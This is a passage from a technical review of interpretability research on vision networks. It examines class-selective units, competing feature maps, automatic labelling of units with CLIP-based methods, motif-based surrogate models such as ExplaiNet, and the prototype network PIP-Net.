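*What Do Neurons Listen To?* (2026) reported a similar result for sound. It identified units specific to certain classes in a general-purpose audio model. Switching those units off harmed classification of their classes more than switching off random units.

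Removing units one at a time can also be misleading when several maps carry the same information, because removing any one of them does little harm even if the network needs that information. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, avoided this problem by changing selectivity during training. They added a term to the training objective that rewarded or penalised the average selectivity of all maps, and trained 20 networks for each setting.

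In a ResNet-18 trained on Tiny ImageNet, reducing average selectivity from 0.35 to 0.22 raised accuracy from 51.6% to 53.6%. Even at 0.12, the network was about as accurate as one trained without the selectivity penalty. In a ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10, reducing selectivity by 60% did not affect accuracy, and reducing it by about 95% changed accuracy by only 2%. Even the smallest increase in selectivity tested reduced accuracy on Tiny ImageNet, and the strongest setting reduced it to about 25%.

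They also checked whether selectivity had merely shifted from single maps to combinations of maps. In most layers it had not, since even the most selective combination became less selective as the penalty grew. But in the last two convolutional layers, the most selective combination remained about as selective as before. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) draws a strong conclusion from this work, calling the selectivity of single neurons a possible "red herring" for anyone trying to understand a network.

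Later work suggests that this depends on the layer. Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023), in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, followed ResNet-50s through training on ImageNet. Class selectivity rose sharply in all layers at the start, then soon fell in the early and middle layers but stayed high in the last of the network's four modules. Penalising selectivity from the start of training reduced accuracy substantially, but penalising it from the fifth epoch made little difference. The researchers describe the selective units that remain in early and middle layers as vestiges of early training.

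They also removed maps cumulatively, starting with the most selective. This did less damage than removing maps at random in the early and middle layers, but more in the last module. The result for the last module differs from what Morcos and colleagues found in later layers, perhaps because removing many selective maps also removes the duplicates that can hide each one's importance.

Gripon and colleagues therefore found the differences in layer 48, in the part of a ResNet-50 where class-selective maps are most likely to matter, which makes those maps good candidates for a removal experiment. The experiment is still needed because these studies all used networks without competing groups, where removing one map can't cause another to win in its place.

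A map can specialise in a feature without specialising in a class. A map that wins only on stripes would respond to tigers, zebras and deckchairs, so its class selectivity could be low even though it was clear what the map detected. The harm that Leavitt and Morcos found from increasing class selectivity is therefore not necessarily evidence against competition, even if competition makes maps specialise. Morcos and colleagues point out that they did not measure selectivity for features. The nearly equal win shares in layer 1 of the DecisiveNet also don't show that its maps failed to specialise, because two classes can contain similar amounts of the same edges and colours.

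## Can the winning units be named?

Win shares can miss a unit that specialises in a feature such as stripes rather than a class, but someone could still name the unit by looking at the images that activate it. Panousis and Chatzis made the most direct attempt to name competing units. In DISCOVER, they automatically generated a text label for each unit in a layer, so that a reader could look up the few units that win for an image. They report that competition improves the labels slightly and makes the list of active units much shorter than in an ordinary network, though the difference in length is partly due to the ordinary network's activation function, GELU.

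### How a unit gets its label

The method comes from *CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022). It needs a set of probe images and a list of concepts, which can be any words or phrases. It also needs CLIP, a pair of networks, one for images and one for text, trained together on images with captions. CLIP turns each image or text into a list of numbers, and an image and a text that fits it get similar lists. Labelling takes four steps:

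1. CLIP scores how well each concept fits each probe image.
2. The network under study processes the same images, and the experimenter records the unit's output for each one. A competing unit outputs zero for every image on which it loses.
3. A similarity measure compares the unit's outputs with each concept's scores.
4. The concept with the closest match becomes the unit's label.

Here is an invented example with four probe images and three concepts:

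| Probe image | Unit's output | Fit with "stripes" | Fit with "zebra" | Fit with "horse" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zebra | 6 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Striped shirt | 4 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Horse | 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Beach | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The simplest measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two columns are proportional and 0 when they have nothing in common. The unit's outputs have a similarity of 0.96 with "stripes", 0.85 with "zebra" and 0.45 with "horse", so its label is "stripes". If the list didn't include "stripes", the label would be "zebra". Oikarinen and Weng found a similar error in an ordinary network, where their method chose "zebra" for an early unit that probably just detects stripes.

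For most of their results, Panousis and Chatzis used a measure called SoftWPMI, which Oikarinen and Weng had found to work best. It scores a concept $t$ as

$$\text{score}(t) = \sum_x \log\big(1 + w_x\,(P(t \mid x) - 1)\big) - \log P(t)$$

Here $P(t \mid x)$ is the probability CLIP gives to concept $t$ for image $x$, and $w_x$ is the weight of that image. The last term penalises concepts that also fit the strongest images of many other units. In Oikarinen and Weng's settings, the weight falls from 0.998 for the image that activates the unit most strongly to 0.97 for the hundredth. All other images have zero weight, so the label depends on only 100 images.

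That is a small part of what a competing unit does. With 50,000 probe images and groups of 16, a unit wins on 3,125 images on average, and its label would reflect about 3% of them. Oikarinen and Weng looked at images further down the ranking in two ordinary ResNets. Labels usually fitted the top 0.1% of images well, but many images in the top 1% and 5% showed quite different things. In groups of 16, the top 5% would include four fifths of an average unit's wins. A label may therefore do little to explain why a unit wins with a middling value.

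### Labels for hidden units

All the label results in DISCOVER are for transformers, although Panousis and Chatzis also trained a convolutional ResNet-18 with competing maps. In the transformers, they recorded each unit's output for the class token, an extra element that gathers information about the whole image. Each group of units therefore has one contest per image.

Feature maps compete at every location, and the method would average each map's values over all locations. A map that wins at one of four locations with a value of 8 would then have the same average as a map that wins at all four with values of 2. Most maps would also win somewhere in most images, so few averages would be zero. The transformer results therefore don't show how well the method would label competing feature maps.

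The main comparison uses the last hidden layer of DeiT-Tiny in which units compete. Panousis and Chatzis used CLIP's text network to measure how similar the units' labels were to the ImageNet class names. Broden is a collection of labelled images, and the word lists contain the most common English words.

| Probe images | Concept list | No competition | Groups of 16 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
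| ImageNet | Broden labels | 0.6250 | 0.6460 | 0.0210 |
| ImageNet | 3,000 words | 0.6226 | 0.6650 | 0.0424 |
| ImageNet | 10,000 words | 0.6187 | 0.6553 | 0.0366 |
| ImageNet | 20,000 words | 0.6128 | 0.6455 | 0.0327 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet classes | 0.5850 | 0.5854 | 0.0004 |
| CIFAR-100 | 20,000 words | 0.6392 | 0.6533 | 0.0141 |
| Broden | 20,000 words | 0.6338 | 0.6470 | 0.0132 |
| ImageNet and Broden | 20,000 words | 0.6299 | 0.6333 | 0.0034 |

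The competing network scores higher in every row. With a second text network, it again scores higher in all of them, by 0.003 to 0.021. But every row uses the same two networks, labelled with different images and words, so these are not eight independent tests. Two ordinary networks trained from different starting points might differ by as much. When Panousis and Chatzis labelled the competing network with a variant of cosine similarity instead, three of its 16 scores fell below those of the ordinary network.

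The scores are also hard to interpret. Oikarinen and Weng designed this test for output units, where each unit's correct name is the class it stands for. With the ImageNet classes as the concept list, the output units of an ordinary ResNet-50 scored 0.99. A hidden unit has no correct class name, and the 768 units in this layer can't be paired one to one with 1,000 classes. Panousis and Chatzis don't say which name they compared with which unit, or how high randomly chosen labels would score.

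Both networks score lowest with the list of class names, and the gain from competition almost disappears. If hidden units stood for classes, this list should show it most clearly, because it contains the exact names. The result doesn't rule out specialisation, since "stripes" could be an excellent label for a hidden unit and still score poorly against "zebra". For the same reason, a higher score is not clear evidence that the labels are more accurate.

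### Labels for output units

Panousis and Chatzis also counted how many output units received exactly the right class name. The final column is for DeiT-Small, a larger transformer whose units compete in groups of 12.

| Probe images | ResNet-50, no competition | DeiT-Tiny, no competition | DeiT-Tiny, groups of 8 | DeiT-Tiny, groups of 16 | DeiT-Small, groups of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 46.2% | 53.0% | 53.1% | 50.8% | 56.1% |
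| Broden | 70.5% | 68.8% | 67.4% | 67.4% | 68.1% |
| ImageNet | 95.0% | 95.0% | 96.0% | 95.3% | 95.6% |
| ImageNet and Broden | 95.4% | 95.2% | 95.7% | 95.5% | 94.8% |
| Average, as published | 76.78% | 78.00% | 78.05% | 78.30% | 78.65% |

The published averages for DeiT-Tiny are 78.00% without competition, 78.05% with groups of 8 and 78.30% with groups of 16. The 78.30% appears to be a mistake, since the four figures above it average 77.25%, which is lower than the average without competition. The gain of 0.05 points with groups of 8 amounts to two more correct labels out of 4,000.

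Panousis and Chatzis stress a 10-point gain on CIFAR-100, but they compare a DeiT-Small with competition to a ResNet-50. The ordinary DeiT-Tiny already beats the ResNet-50 by 6.8 points on the same images, so much of the gain probably comes from using a transformer. They report no comparison with an ordinary DeiT-Small, which would isolate the effect of competition.

This test provides little evidence about whether winning units can be named, because output units don't compete. Training gives each output unit a class to detect, whatever happens in the hidden layers.

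### Forty-eight active units or 757?

For one ImageNet photograph, Panousis and Chatzis contrast the 48 active units of a DeiT-Tiny with groups of 16 with 757 in the ordinary network. Many of the 757 probably count only because of GELU, which multiplies an input $x$ by the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below $x$. The table compares its outputs with those of ReLU:

| Input | 2 | 0.5 | −0.75 | −2 | −3 |
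|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GELU | 1.95 | 0.35 | −0.17 | −0.05 | −0.004 |

All five GELU outputs count as active, but only two of the ReLU outputs do. Panousis and Chatzis describe the units at GELU's minimum of about −0.17 as those with the smallest responses, but an input of −3 gives an output much closer to zero. The comparison lacks a DeiT-Tiny with ReLU, for which the rough estimate was about 200 active units.

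The printed outputs also suggest that the ordinary network relies on few strong units for this photograph. Its strongest unit outputs 3.06 and its seventh strongest outputs 0.71, less than a quarter as much. With groups of 16, the strongest unit outputs 11.6 and the seventh strongest 5.96, about half as much. Hundreds of small outputs can add up, but someone who inspected only the strongest units might find a short list in either network.

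Panousis and Chatzis argue that the competing networks' labels fit the photograph better than the ordinary network's. With groups of 16, four of the seven strongest units have labels about white fur or a white dog, while the ordinary network's top seven include "red/orange beak & legs". With groups of 8, however, the top seven also include "cabbage-like leaves". One photograph isn't enough to tell which network usually gets more fitting labels.

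Another problem is that units with the same label can have very different outputs. With groups of 16, three of the listed units are labelled "large/fluffy white dog", and their outputs are 9.89, 7.71 and 0.35. In the ordinary network, two units share this label, with outputs of 1.46 and −0.17. Units can differ in scale, but such large gaps suggest that the label leaves out something important about what each unit responds to.

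Each prediction averages four random draws with 48 winners each, so up to 192 units could contribute to it. Chance also affects the labelling, because a unit that loses a draw outputs zero even for an image that suits it well.

### One unit, several names

For another photograph, Panousis and Chatzis labelled the same units of a competing DeiT-Tiny with three similarity measures. These are four of the seven strongest:

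| Unit's output | Cosine similarity | WPMI | SoftWPMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.5 | Belgian Malinois | ferret | ferret |
| 9.55 | green/yellow eyes | ferret | ferret |
| 8.51 | herd Alpine ibex | black stripes on legs | black/white stripes |
| 7.53 | gray fur/white tips | fox | fox |

The strongest unit appears to detect either a breed of dog or a ferret, depending on which of three measures is used to label it. Only two of the top seven units get the same label from all three measures.

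Cosine similarity may be a poor measure. When Oikarinen and Weng labelled the output units of a ResNet-50, cosine similarity gave the correct class name for only 10% of them, compared with 61% for WPMI and 77% for SoftWPMI. WPMI, which uses only a fixed set of the images that activate a unit most strongly, also agrees with SoftWPMI on most of the units above. But the two measures are closely related, so their agreement is weak evidence that their labels are right.

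A measure that labels output units better may also label hidden units worse. In a DeiT-Small with competing units, SoftWPMI labels one unit "doberman", while a measure that compares rankings labels it "black/tan coloration". The unit also responds strongly to an image for which both measures label the most strongly responding unit "sea turtle". If that image shows a turtle, "black/tan coloration" is the more plausible label.

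### How far can automatic labels be trusted?

Oikarinen and Weng checked labels for 500 randomly chosen units in two ordinary ResNets. Two people looked at the ten images that activated each unit most and judged whether the label fitted. The average score was 65.5%, counting "maybe" as half. Oikarinen and Weng also estimated that 20% to 30% of units have no simple label. If so, even a perfect labelling method would leave some winners without a useful name.

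A later paper, *CoSy* (Kopf, Bommer and colleagues, 2024), tests a unit's label by generating images of it and checking whether the unit responds more strongly to them than to ordinary photographs. The score (AUC) is the chance that a randomly chosen generated image activates the unit more than a randomly chosen photograph does, so 0.5 means the label is useless. Labels from CLIP-Dissect scored 0.95 on a ResNet-50 but only 0.78 on ViT-B/16, a transformer similar in design to DeiT. In a ResNet-18, labels were generally worse in earlier layers. MILAN, which writes free-form descriptions of the images that activate a unit most, scored between 0.44 and 0.65.

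High scores on such tests can still be misleading. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, give the example of a unit that responds only to dogs and cats. If someone labels it "animal" and checks only the images that activate it most strongly, every image fits, although the unit ignores bears and monkeys. To test 18 ways of scoring labels, they made correct labels too broad or too narrow and checked whether the scores fell. Only five methods passed, including correlation. Checking only the strongest images failed, WPMI was borderline, and scores based on generated pictures favoured labels that were too narrow.

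This matters especially for competing networks, because most of the failures involved units that rarely respond. Nearly all the scores could detect an overly broad label when units responded to more than 10% of inputs, but with groups of 16, a unit wins on only 6.25% of images on average. Larger groups therefore shorten the list of winners but make their labels harder to check.

*LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) used both kinds of test. Its method has a language model propose a label for a unit, measures how strongly the unit responds to generated pictures of what the label describes, and repeats this ten times, using earlier results as a guide. For about a quarter of units, the best label wasn't in the original list of concepts. The correlations show how well each label predicts the unit's response to ordinary photographs, with 1 being perfect.

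| Network | Labelling method | AUC | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | CLIP-Dissect | 0.87 | 0.033 |
| ResNet-50 | LINE | 0.97 | 0.081 |
| ViT-B/16 | CLIP-Dissect | 0.74 | 0.007 |
| ViT-B/16 | LINE | 0.94 | 0.026 |

Labels with an AUC above 0.9 can thus predict very little of what a unit does on ordinary images. The correlations may be low partly because another model judged how well each label fits each photograph, and that model makes mistakes. Units that respond to several unrelated things would also lower the correlations.

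Labels can also change with the choice of probe images. In *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025) ran CLIP-Dissect 100 times, each time on a new random sample from the same set of images. On average, a unit's most common label came up in 66.9% of runs for a ResNet-50 and 51.2% for ViT-B/16. It took about three labels per unit to cover 90% of the runs in the ResNet-50, and about six in ViT-B/16. If DISCOVER's labels were as unstable as those of ViT-B/16, about 23 of the 48 winners would get a label other than their most common one in any given run. Some of these changes would be harmless, such as "fox" becoming "foxes", but others would name a different animal, such as "ferret" becoming "Belgian Malinois".

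These reliability tests used networks without competing groups. Competition could make labels more reliable by giving each unit a narrower role, or less reliable by leaving fewer images to judge it by. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (2026) later covered labelling in a related design, sparse autoencoders trained on CLIP's internal values, some of which keep only the k strongest features. Its method gives the labelling model contrasting examples to help it choose a name. For competing units, the obvious contrast would be images on which another unit in the group wins, since these could show what separates a "ferret" unit from the others.

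### Does a named unit affect the decision?

Even an accurate label describes only what activates a unit. Panousis and Chatzis didn't switch any units off to see whether the network's answer changed, so their labels can't show which units the answer depended on.

Editing an image can test whether a unit responds to the object it is named after. Zaigrajew and colleagues used an image model to remove the labelled object from photographs while keeping the rest of the scene. Removing a volcano or a steam train reduced the corresponding unit's response almost to zero, although the edits sometimes failed or left traces that could affect the result. The drop in response supports the label, but it doesn't show what the unit contributes to the class score.

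Oikarinen and Weng came closer to connecting names with decisions. For each image, they found the unit in the last hidden layer of an ordinary ResNet-50 that added most to the winning class score. They guessed the network's answer by choosing the class name most similar to that unit's label. The guess matched the network's answer for 10.3% of images, compared with the 0.1% expected from random guessing among 1,000 classes. However, they point out that the unit that adds most to a class score often has a completely different role from that class. Running the same test on a DeiT-Tiny with and without competition would show whether competition makes the names more useful for predicting decisions.

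## Can a list of winners predict what the network decides?

Oikarinen and Weng guessed a network's answer from the label of a single unit and were right for about one image in ten. Kaplanoglou and Diamantaras (2024), in *Learning local discrete features in explainable-by-design convolutional neural networks*, tried to predict a network's answer without labelling any units. They made an ordered list of the feature maps that responded most strongly at each location and fitted a simple statistical model to these lists. On handwritten digits, the model gave the same answer as the network for 99.62% of images. They call the network and the model together ExplaiNet.

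### A competition that removes nothing

ExplaiNet uses soft competition, which boosts stronger maps relative to weaker ones without setting any to zero. All the maps in a layer form one group. At each location, the layer turns each value $a_i$ into

$$z_i = a_i\,\big(1 + \text{softmax}(a)_i\big)$$

Here are the softmax shares and the results when the six values from the earlier comparison of activation functions all compete in one group:

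| Map | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value before competition | 5 | 4 | 3 | 1 | −1 | −2 |
| Share | 0.656 | 0.241 | 0.089 | 0.012 | 0.002 | 0.001 |
| Value after competition | 8.28 | 4.96 | 3.27 | 1.01 | −1.00 | −2.00 |

Map 1's lead over map 2 grows from 1 to 3.3, but map 2's value doesn't fall. Both maps also keep learning, because a small increase in map 1's input raises its output by 2.8 times as much, and the factor for map 2 is 2.0. Kaplanoglou and Diamantaras expect the stronger training signal for winners to make maps specialise. The factor can become negative when strongly negative values compete, so they recommend stronger weight decay (a penalty on large weights) or limiting the inputs to between −6 and 6.

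This competition doesn't seem to reduce accuracy. On MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits, Kaplanoglou and Diamantaras trained 17 sizes of network with and without competition, using the same settings. The version with competition had the lower average error in nine of the 17, which is effectively a tie. On four other sets of small images, including CIFAR-10, it was more accurate in 33 of 34 comparisons. The gains on CIFAR-10 were 0.2 to 0.6 points, averaged over five or ten runs. Some of the improvement may come from weight decay, the one training setting they allowed to differ. All the networks were small, with at most about a million weights.

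### Turning the values into motifs

Kaplanoglou and Diamantaras ran the explanation method on one 18-layer network with 16 maps per layer, trained on MNIST. The network has eight levels, each with two convolutional layers and a skip connection. At every location on every level, the method lists the four strongest maps in order. For the six values above, the list would be 1, 2, 3, 4, and it would stay the same if map 1's value were 50 instead of 5.

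There are 16 × 15 × 14 × 13 = 43,680 possible ordered lists of four winners from 16 maps. At level 5, the training images produced 33,414 of them, or 76%. Kaplanoglou and Diamantaras write that only a tiny fraction of the possible orderings occur in a trained network. That is true of complete orderings of all 16 maps, of which there are about 21 trillion, but not of these lists of four. Nobody could learn what each of the 33,414 lists means, so the method has to compress them.

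It does this with software from molecular biology that searches DNA for motifs, short patterns that recur with small variations. DNA has four letters, so the method first writes each map's number as two base-4 digits. If the digits 0 to 3 stand for A, C, G and T, map 11 becomes "GT", and a list of four maps becomes an eight-letter word. The software finds a common pattern, sets aside the words that contain it and looks for the next, up to 96 patterns per level.

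Each motif is a table of the probability of each letter at each of the eight positions, so slightly different lists can match the same motif. The method then replaces the list at each location with a matching motif's number. One motif at level 1 marks black background, for example, and another marks an edge.

The conversion to letters gives maps 8 to 11 the same first letter, so the software may treat them as similar, although the maps are numbered arbitrarily. Kaplanoglou and Diamantaras suggest adapting the software to larger alphabets, which would make the conversion unnecessary.

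More seriously, the lists don't fully describe what the next level receives. The other 12 maps still pass on their values, unlike the losers in hard competition. The method also ranks the maps before the network rescales them and adds the values from the skip connection. Suppose the skip connection adds 1 to map 1 and 7 to map 2 in the table above. Map 2 then has the larger value, 11.96 compared with 9.28 for map 1, but the list still puts map 1 first.

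### Predicting the digit

The model that predicts the network's answer is a naive Bayes classifier. For each digit, it uses how often the network gives that answer and how often each motif appears somewhere in the images that receive it. For a new image, it multiplies these probabilities and picks the digit with the largest product:

$$\text{answer} = \arg\max_c \; P(c) \prod_i P(m_i \mid c)$$

Here $c$ is a digit and the $m_i$ are the motifs present in the image. Suppose a "loop" motif appears in 90% of the images the network calls 8 and 5% of those it calls 1, while a "vertical stroke" motif appears in 40% of the images it calls 8 and 95% of those it calls 1. If both digits are equally common and an image contains both motifs, the products are 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36 for 8 and 0.05 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05 for 1, so the model predicts 8.

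The model is called naive because it treats the motifs as independent once the digit is known. Kaplanoglou and Diamantaras justify this by noting that the same filter moves across the whole image. But neighbouring patches share pixels, so their motifs are probably related, and the model may count the same evidence twice.

They fitted a separate model at each level. The last two columns show how accurately each model predicted its level's motifs from those on the level below, first averaged over all motifs and then over the best-predicted fifth.

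| Level | Motifs | Same answer as network | Correct digit | Motifs predicted, average | Motifs predicted, best fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96 | 9.80% | 9.92% | – | – |
| 2 | 85 | 9.92% | 10.02% | 92.5% | 99.6% |
| 3 | 96 | 17.31% | 17.42% | 70.0% | 88.7% |
| 4 | 85 | 17.86% | 18.00% | 92.4% | 97.5% |
| 5 | 96 | 52.99% | 53.09% | 88.9% | 95.7% |
| 6 | 73 | 80.94% | 81.04% | 98.7% | 99.7% |
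| 7 | 58 | 98.23% | 98.21% | 88.5% | 96.9% |
| 8 | 60 | 99.62% | 99.50% | 69.3% | 88.1% |

The motifs present in an image at the last level almost determine the network's answer, but those at the first two levels are useless for predicting it. Always guessing 1 would do slightly better, matching the network about 11% of the time, because 1 is the most common digit in the test images.

Kaplanoglou and Diamantaras conclude that the presence of a particular early feature isn't a cause of the network's answer. An early motif covers only a small patch, 7 by 7 pixels at level 1, and most digits contain similar bits of stroke. But the model also doesn't use where the motifs are or how often they occur, so it can't distinguish the horizontal stroke often found at the bottom of a 2 from the one at the top of a 7 if the same motif marks both.

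This loss is greatest at the early levels. Level 1 has 784 locations and 96 motifs, so a typical image may contain a large share of the motifs, whatever the digit. Level 8 has only 16 locations, so at most 16 of its 60 motifs can be present. The low scores don't show that early winners are irrelevant, because everything the later levels use passes through the output of level 1. A model that included the winners' positions might predict the answer much better.

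### How impressive is 99.62%?

The network identifies 99.58% of these digits correctly, so a person who knew nothing about it could match its decisions 99.58% of the time by giving the correct answers. The motif model matches the network's decisions on four more images in every 10,000.

A better test is whether the model reproduces the network's mistakes, since these can't be predicted just by recognising digits. The network got 42 images wrong, the motif model got 50 wrong, and the two disagreed on 38. The model therefore gave the same wrong answer as the network on between 12 and 27 images, so it failed to reproduce at least 15 of the network's 42 mistakes. Even the shared mistakes are only weak evidence that the model captures how the network works, because some handwritten digits are hard for any classifier.

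Kaplanoglou and Diamantaras also appear to have scored the model on the same images they used to estimate its probabilities. This probably made little difference at level 8, where the model estimates about 600 probabilities from 10,000 images, but the published figure doesn't show how well the model would do on new images.

### Following the motifs back to the image

Accurate predictions from one level to the next matter more for tracing a decision than agreement with the network's answer. Knowing that a certain motif at level 8 usually means "7" explains only the last step. To connect that motif to the image, one has to know which motifs at level 7 produced it, which motifs at level 6 produced those, and so on.

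Kaplanoglou and Diamantaras therefore predicted the motif at each location from the motifs in the 3 by 3 area of the level below. Average accuracy ranged from 69.3% at level 8 to 98.7%. The level 8 motifs, which best predict the network's answer, are thus the hardest to explain in terms of earlier ones.

Errors also accumulate from level to level. Multiplying the seven averages gives 32%, which is roughly how often one could follow a single motif correctly from level 8 to level 1 if errors at different levels were independent. Using only the best-predicted fifth of motifs at each level raises this to 70%. A real trace would branch to nine locations at each step, so it would have more chances to go wrong, though not every error would matter.

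Skip connections may explain part of the difficulty. The motif at level 7 describes the values before the skip connection's values are added, but level 8 receives the sum. Two locations with the same motif can therefore send quite different values to level 8. Kaplanoglou and Diamantaras also trained DenseNets, in which each layer receives the outputs of several earlier layers, and note that these links would be harder to measure in those networks.

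### Would an ordinary network do as well?

The results don't show whether competition made the network easier to predict, because neither the paper nor its appendices apply the explanation method to an ordinary ResNet. This would have been easy to do. The softmax doesn't change the order of the values, so the method needs only the maps with the largest values before competition, and it can rank an ordinary network's maps the same way. Kaplanoglou and Diamantaras had even trained ten ordinary ResNets of the same size on MNIST, with an average error of 0.387%, compared with 0.374% for the version with competition.

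The closest substitute comes from He, Lei and colleagues (2021), in *Neural networks behave as hash encoders*. Like Srivastava and colleagues, they applied the nearest-neighbour method to the on-off patterns of ReLU units in ordinary networks. On MNIST, this gave the correct digit for 99.32% of images with a ResNet-18 and 99.49% with a ResNet-34. The motif model's 99.50% is hardly better, but the model needs only 60 motifs from one level, while He and colleagues used the whole network's pattern.

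They also found that, in fully connected networks trained on CIFAR-10, patterns from the first layer predicted the class relatively poorly. Later layers did better, and the last did about as well as the whole network. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) likewise found that classes become steadily easier to separate in deeper layers. We would therefore expect agreement to rise from level 1 to level 8 even without competition.

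High agreement on MNIST doesn't require competition either. *A Framework to Learn with Interpretation* (2020), from which Kaplanoglou and Diamantaras took their measure of agreement, trained a simple explanatory model alongside a small convolutional network. With 25 features, the explanatory model matched the network's answer for 98.7% of MNIST images. On CIFAR-10, a similar model with 36 features reached 93.2%. For LIME, a popular method that approximates a network with simpler models, agreement fell from 95.6% on MNIST to 31.5% on CIFAR-10. ExplaiNet's 99.62% may also fall on harder images, but Kaplanoglou and Diamantaras didn't run the explanation method on their CIFAR-10 networks.

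### A good imitation can be a poor explanation

The naive Bayes classifier is a surrogate, a simpler model that imitates a more complex one. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, describes comparing the two models' outputs as a common test. But models can give the same answers for different reasons.

*Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models that give similar answers also depend on the same parts of a text. Eleven models answered yes-or-no questions about short texts, and the researchers removed one sentence at a time to see how much each answer changed. The median agreement between pairs of models was 0.72 for the answers but only 0.45 for the effects of removing sentences, where 1 is perfect agreement.

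As with ExplaiNet, much of the agreement on answers came from both models being right. For one pair, agreement was 0.66 over all questions, but Chlenski and colleagues found only 0.42 on questions whose correct answer was yes and 0.35 on those whose correct answer was no.

They also tested an internal signal, the attention a model gives to each part of the text. Different models had very similar attention patterns, with a median agreement of 0.90, but these patterns explained less than 1% of the variation in the effect of removing a sentence. A pattern inside a network can therefore be consistent across models and still predict poorly what the answer depends on.

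A surrogate can also miss what makes the original model accurate. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, trained a neural network to predict medical insurance costs and fitted a linear surrogate to its predictions. The surrogate reproduced 92% of the variation in the network's predictions but explained only 67% of the variation in the actual costs. The network explained 87%, and a linear model trained directly on the costs explained 78%. ExplaiNet's surrogate avoided this problem on MNIST, where it was almost as accurate as the network.

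A close match also doesn't show that an explanation is the only one. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) found that several parts of the same network could reproduce its behaviour, and that one part could have several interpretations. In ExplaiNet, another summary of level 8, such as the average value of each map, might predict the answer equally well.

Changing the rankings inside the network would be a more direct test. One could first alter the sizes of the values at level 8 while keeping their order, as Göring and colleagues randomised the sizes of values while keeping their signs. If the network's answers stayed the same, the order would be enough for the network as well as for the surrogate. One could then swap a winner with a map outside the top four and check whether the answer changes as the motif probabilities predict. Kaplanoglou and Diamantaras don't appear to have published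 such a test, or the missing comparison with an ordinary ResNet, in 2025 or 2026. *ConwayNet*, a later network with lateral inhibition, was tested by changing its input images, but not its rankings.

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that people should use models that are interpretable in themselves instead of explaining opaque ones afterwards. Kaplanoglou and Diamantaras describe ExplaiNet as "explainable-by-design", but Rudin's objection still applies, because the network decides using all its values and the motif model plays no part in the decision. Letting the motif model decide instead would make the last step of the explanation exact, but on MNIST it would have meant 50 mistakes instead of 42. The path from the image to the motifs at level 8 would still be just as hard to follow.

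## What if the class score is built directly on the winners?

Unlike ExplaiNet, some networks calculate each class score from the winning maps themselves, so the last step of the explanation is the calculation that produced the answer. An ordinary class score can also be split into exact contributions, as in the cat and dog example, but competition might give a shorter list of contributions, from maps that people can recognise.

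### A scoring sheet of image parts

Nauta, Schlötterer and colleagues (2023), in *PIP-Net*, wanted each feature map in the last convolutional layer to detect one kind of object part, such as a wheel or a beak. They call such a map a prototype. The network computes its class scores in three steps:

1. At each location, a softmax turns the values of all the maps into shares that add up to 1. The whole layer is therefore one group.
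2. For each map, the network keeps only the largest share at any location. This presence score, between 0 and 1, indicates whether the part appears anywhere in the image.
3. For each class, the network multiplies the presence scores by learned weights and adds up the products.

Suppose the presence scores are 0.9 for "wheel", 0.8 for "headlight" and 0.05 for "beak", and the weights for "car" are 2, 1 and 0. The score for "car" is then 1.8 + 0.8 + 0 = 2.6. No weight is negative, so a prototype can add evidence for a class but never subtract it, as *MedicalPatchNet* (2025) notes in its description of the method.

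A softmax on its own is soft competition, because the losing maps keep part of the location. Nauta and colleagues push it towards a single winner during training. They alter each image in two ways that would not change what a person sees in it, then compare the shares $z'$ and $z''$ that the two versions produce at the same location:

$$\text{loss} = -\log(z' \cdot z'')$$

The loss is 0 only if the same map takes the whole location in both versions, which makes the product 1. If two maps split the location evenly in both versions, the product is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5 and the loss is 0.69, even though the versions agree perfectly. One map winning every location in every image would also bring the loss to 0, so a second term penalises maps that are absent from a whole batch.

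The network trains on these two terms for ten epochs without class labels, then for 60 more with labels. Nauta and colleagues explain why the training without labels comes first, using clip-art pictures in which children are happy if there is a sun or a dog. A network that learns only from the labels could use one prototype for both and still classify the pictures correctly, but nobody could tell from that prototype whether the network had found a sun or a dog.

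On CUB, a set of photographs of 200 bird species, PIP-Net reached 84.3% accuracy with ConvNeXt-Tiny, a modern convolutional network, as its lower layers (the backbone). An average prediction involved four prototypes for the predicted class and ten across all classes. These counts leave out prototypes with presence scores of 0.1 or less. But 99.3% of the class weights are zero, which leaves only five or six nonzero weights per class, so even the complete sum for a class is short enough to read.

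The sum is short because of the zero weights, not the competition. Nauta and colleagues mention earlier work that fitted a similarly sparse last layer to an ordinary trained network. The softmax's role is to assign each patch mainly to one prototype.

It also complicates interventions, as competition did in the nine-pixel example. Suppose the shares at one location are 0.90 for "wheel", 0.08 for "headlight" and 0.02 for everything else combined. Removing "wheel" after the softmax lowers the "car" score by exactly 1.8 if the map has no other strong location. Removing it before the softmax raises the share of "headlight" at that location from 0.08 to 0.80, even though the patch still shows a wheel.

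Because the shares always add up to 1, even patches of sky or grass must be assigned to some map. PIP-Net can assign them to the 273 of its 768 maps that have no weight for any bird species. It can therefore give an unfamiliar image low scores for every class. With thresholds that accepted 95% of pet photographs, a network trained on pets also accepted 12.9% of bird photographs and 0.9% of car photographs. PIP-Net can't count, because a car with one visible wheel and a car with two can have the same presence score.

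### How pure are the prototypes?

Nauta and colleagues measured whether each prototype stands for a single part of a bird. For each prototype, they took the ten highest-scoring image patches and calculated its purity, the fraction of those patches that contain the centre of the same labelled part, such as the eye.

| Network | Backbone | Purity on test images |
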